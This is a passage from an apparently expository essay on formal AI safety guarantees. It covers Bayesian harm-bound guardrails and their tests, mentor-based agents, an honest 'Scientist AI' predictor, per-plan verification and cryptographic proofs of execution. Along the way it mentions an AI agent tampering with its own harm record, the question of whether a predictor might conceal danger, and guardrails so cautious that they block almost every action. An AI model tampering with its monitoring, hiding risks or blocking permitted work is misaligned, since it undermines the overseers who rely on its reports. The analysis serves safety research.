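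The main theorem is that if the true theory has prior probability P and α is less than δP, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound never falls below the true probability of harm for any action. The proof uses a supermartingale, as in the earlier bound on the tank. When the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior does not rise on average. This reciprocal starts at 1/P, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/(δP) is at most δ. If it never does, the posterior stays above δP, and therefore above α, so the method always keeps the true theory.

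Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, the theorem does not require exchangeable data, so it still applies when an AI's own choices determine what it observes. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent data from a fixed distribution. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm gives a valid bound, but they do not establish how many observations are enough.

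Both results assume that the true theory is on the list, with a prior above zero, and that somebody can calculate the posteriors. On a list long enough to include the true theory of a hospital, that theory would have a tiny prior. If the theories are computer programs and the true one is 1,000 bits long, a typical prior is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For a δ of 1 per cent, α must then be below about 10⁻³⁰³. Observations can eliminate a rival theory that keeps predicting badly, but not one that agrees with the true theory about everything seen so far and predicts disaster only for the action under consideration. Unless such theories have extremely low priors, the method may rule out every new action.

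Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a game with ten levers. The average reward from each lever depended on a hidden string of ten bits, which gave 1,024 equally likely theories. Any single reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. The team ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each setting. The method rarely rejected an action when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At values in between, the method performed much like a simple average over the theories.

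For the theorem to give 95 per cent confidence in this game, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end of the range. With larger values of α, the bound held more often than the theorem guaranteed. But when α was large, the bound usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50 per cent chance of an explosion.

The agent often died even when the guardrail used the true theory, if the guardrail allowed risks of up to 10 per cent per turn. At a 10 per cent risk per turn, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is 93 per cent.

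An agent might also interfere with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records it. Their predictions match until the recording fails, so earlier data can't distinguish the two theories. With a small enough α, the method probably keeps both. If tampering is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can therefore block even the first attempt to tamper.

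### Mentors and honest predictors

Later work reduces the overcaution by letting a trusted mentor take over in doubtful situations. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves that such an agent's average performance eventually at least matches that of the best mentor, and that the agent's own decisions do not cause any given event with a simple description until a mentor has caused that event. The agent considers a universal range of theories, which no computer can do exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also gives guarantees for an agent with a mentor, and notes that an earlier method needed a posterior that is intractable to compute without strong assumptions.

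Bengio's wider programme is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that predicts events without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) bases this system on a posterior over theories. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose training a network to approximate posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than no answer, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. As in Dalrymple's example of a specification, harm that would have happened anyway does not count against the AI.

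The 2026 paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that conceals danger, because concealment would take coordinated errors across many answers, which nothing in the training rewards. But its guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the real world. If the data contain too little about some hazard, the predictor can underestimate it without concealing anything, and the paper does not address such mistakes. The 2024 theorem covers them if the true theory is on the list, but it requires much more caution.

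### Checking one plan at a time

A full proof has to cover every situation a system might meet. Showing that one particular answer is safe is probably easier, as Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024. Suppose the earlier tank, with an inflow of at most 10 litres a minute, contains 62 litres, and an AI proposes to keep the drain shut for three minutes of repairs. The level can reach at most 92 litres, and the normal controller can safely take over from there. The check takes one multiplication and one addition. If the tank contained 75 litres, the level could reach 105, so the verifier would reject the same plan.

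Checking one plan is a smaller task than proving safety in general, because a sensor supplies the starting state and the plan fixes the actions, so only the disturbances are unknown. Wang and colleagues describe one method that simulates the proposed action followed by a learned safety policy. It then calculates a "tube" containing every path that disturbances within set limits could cause, and approves the action only if the tube avoids all unsafe states. This requires no proof that the learned policy is always safe, because the method checks what the policy would do each time.

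For some ways of describing the tube, the computation needed grows only polynomially with the number of variables. But over a long period, the tube may become too wide to be useful, like the verifier's squares in the pendulum example.

Checking plans separately can miss harm that builds up across them. Suppose an AI orders small amounts of a chemical, and each delivery is harmless during the week the check covers. The deliveries could still add up to a dangerous stock. To prevent this, the world model has to track the stock, and each plan has to end in a state from which a safe fallback is available. That condition is much harder to state for an AI that trades, writes software or advises people than for a car that can brake.

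### Proving that a simulation ran correctly

Cryptographers can produce a short proof that a computer ran program P on input x and got output y. Anyone can check the proof much faster than they could repeat the computation, and some versions keep the program's data secret. FlashProve's proofs make this kind of claim about language models.

Such a proof is much weaker than a proof of safety. Suppose P simulates the tank once, with random seed 17, and reports no overflow. The cryptographic proof shows that this rollout was safe in the model. A safety proof would have to show the same for every seed and every permitted starting state.

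Proofs of execution could still make sampling more trustworthy. A developer could prove that three million simulations ran without a failure, which would save a regulator from repeating 340 years of computing. But the regulator would have to choose the seeds after the developer had fixed the model and the controller. Otherwise the developer could run 30 million simulations and submit three million that passed.

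If P is itself a verifier that covers every case, a proof that it ran correctly supports a claim about every future in the model, as long as the verifier has no errors. An enormous check could then have a very short certificate. This is consistent with the earlier conclusion that some safety claims probably have no short proof, because short cryptographic certificates can also exist for false claims. The method is secure only because finding such a certificate would take an infeasible amount of computation. Producing a certificate also requires running the whole check, usually with many times the computation the check alone would need, so the technique cannot help when the check itself is too large to run.
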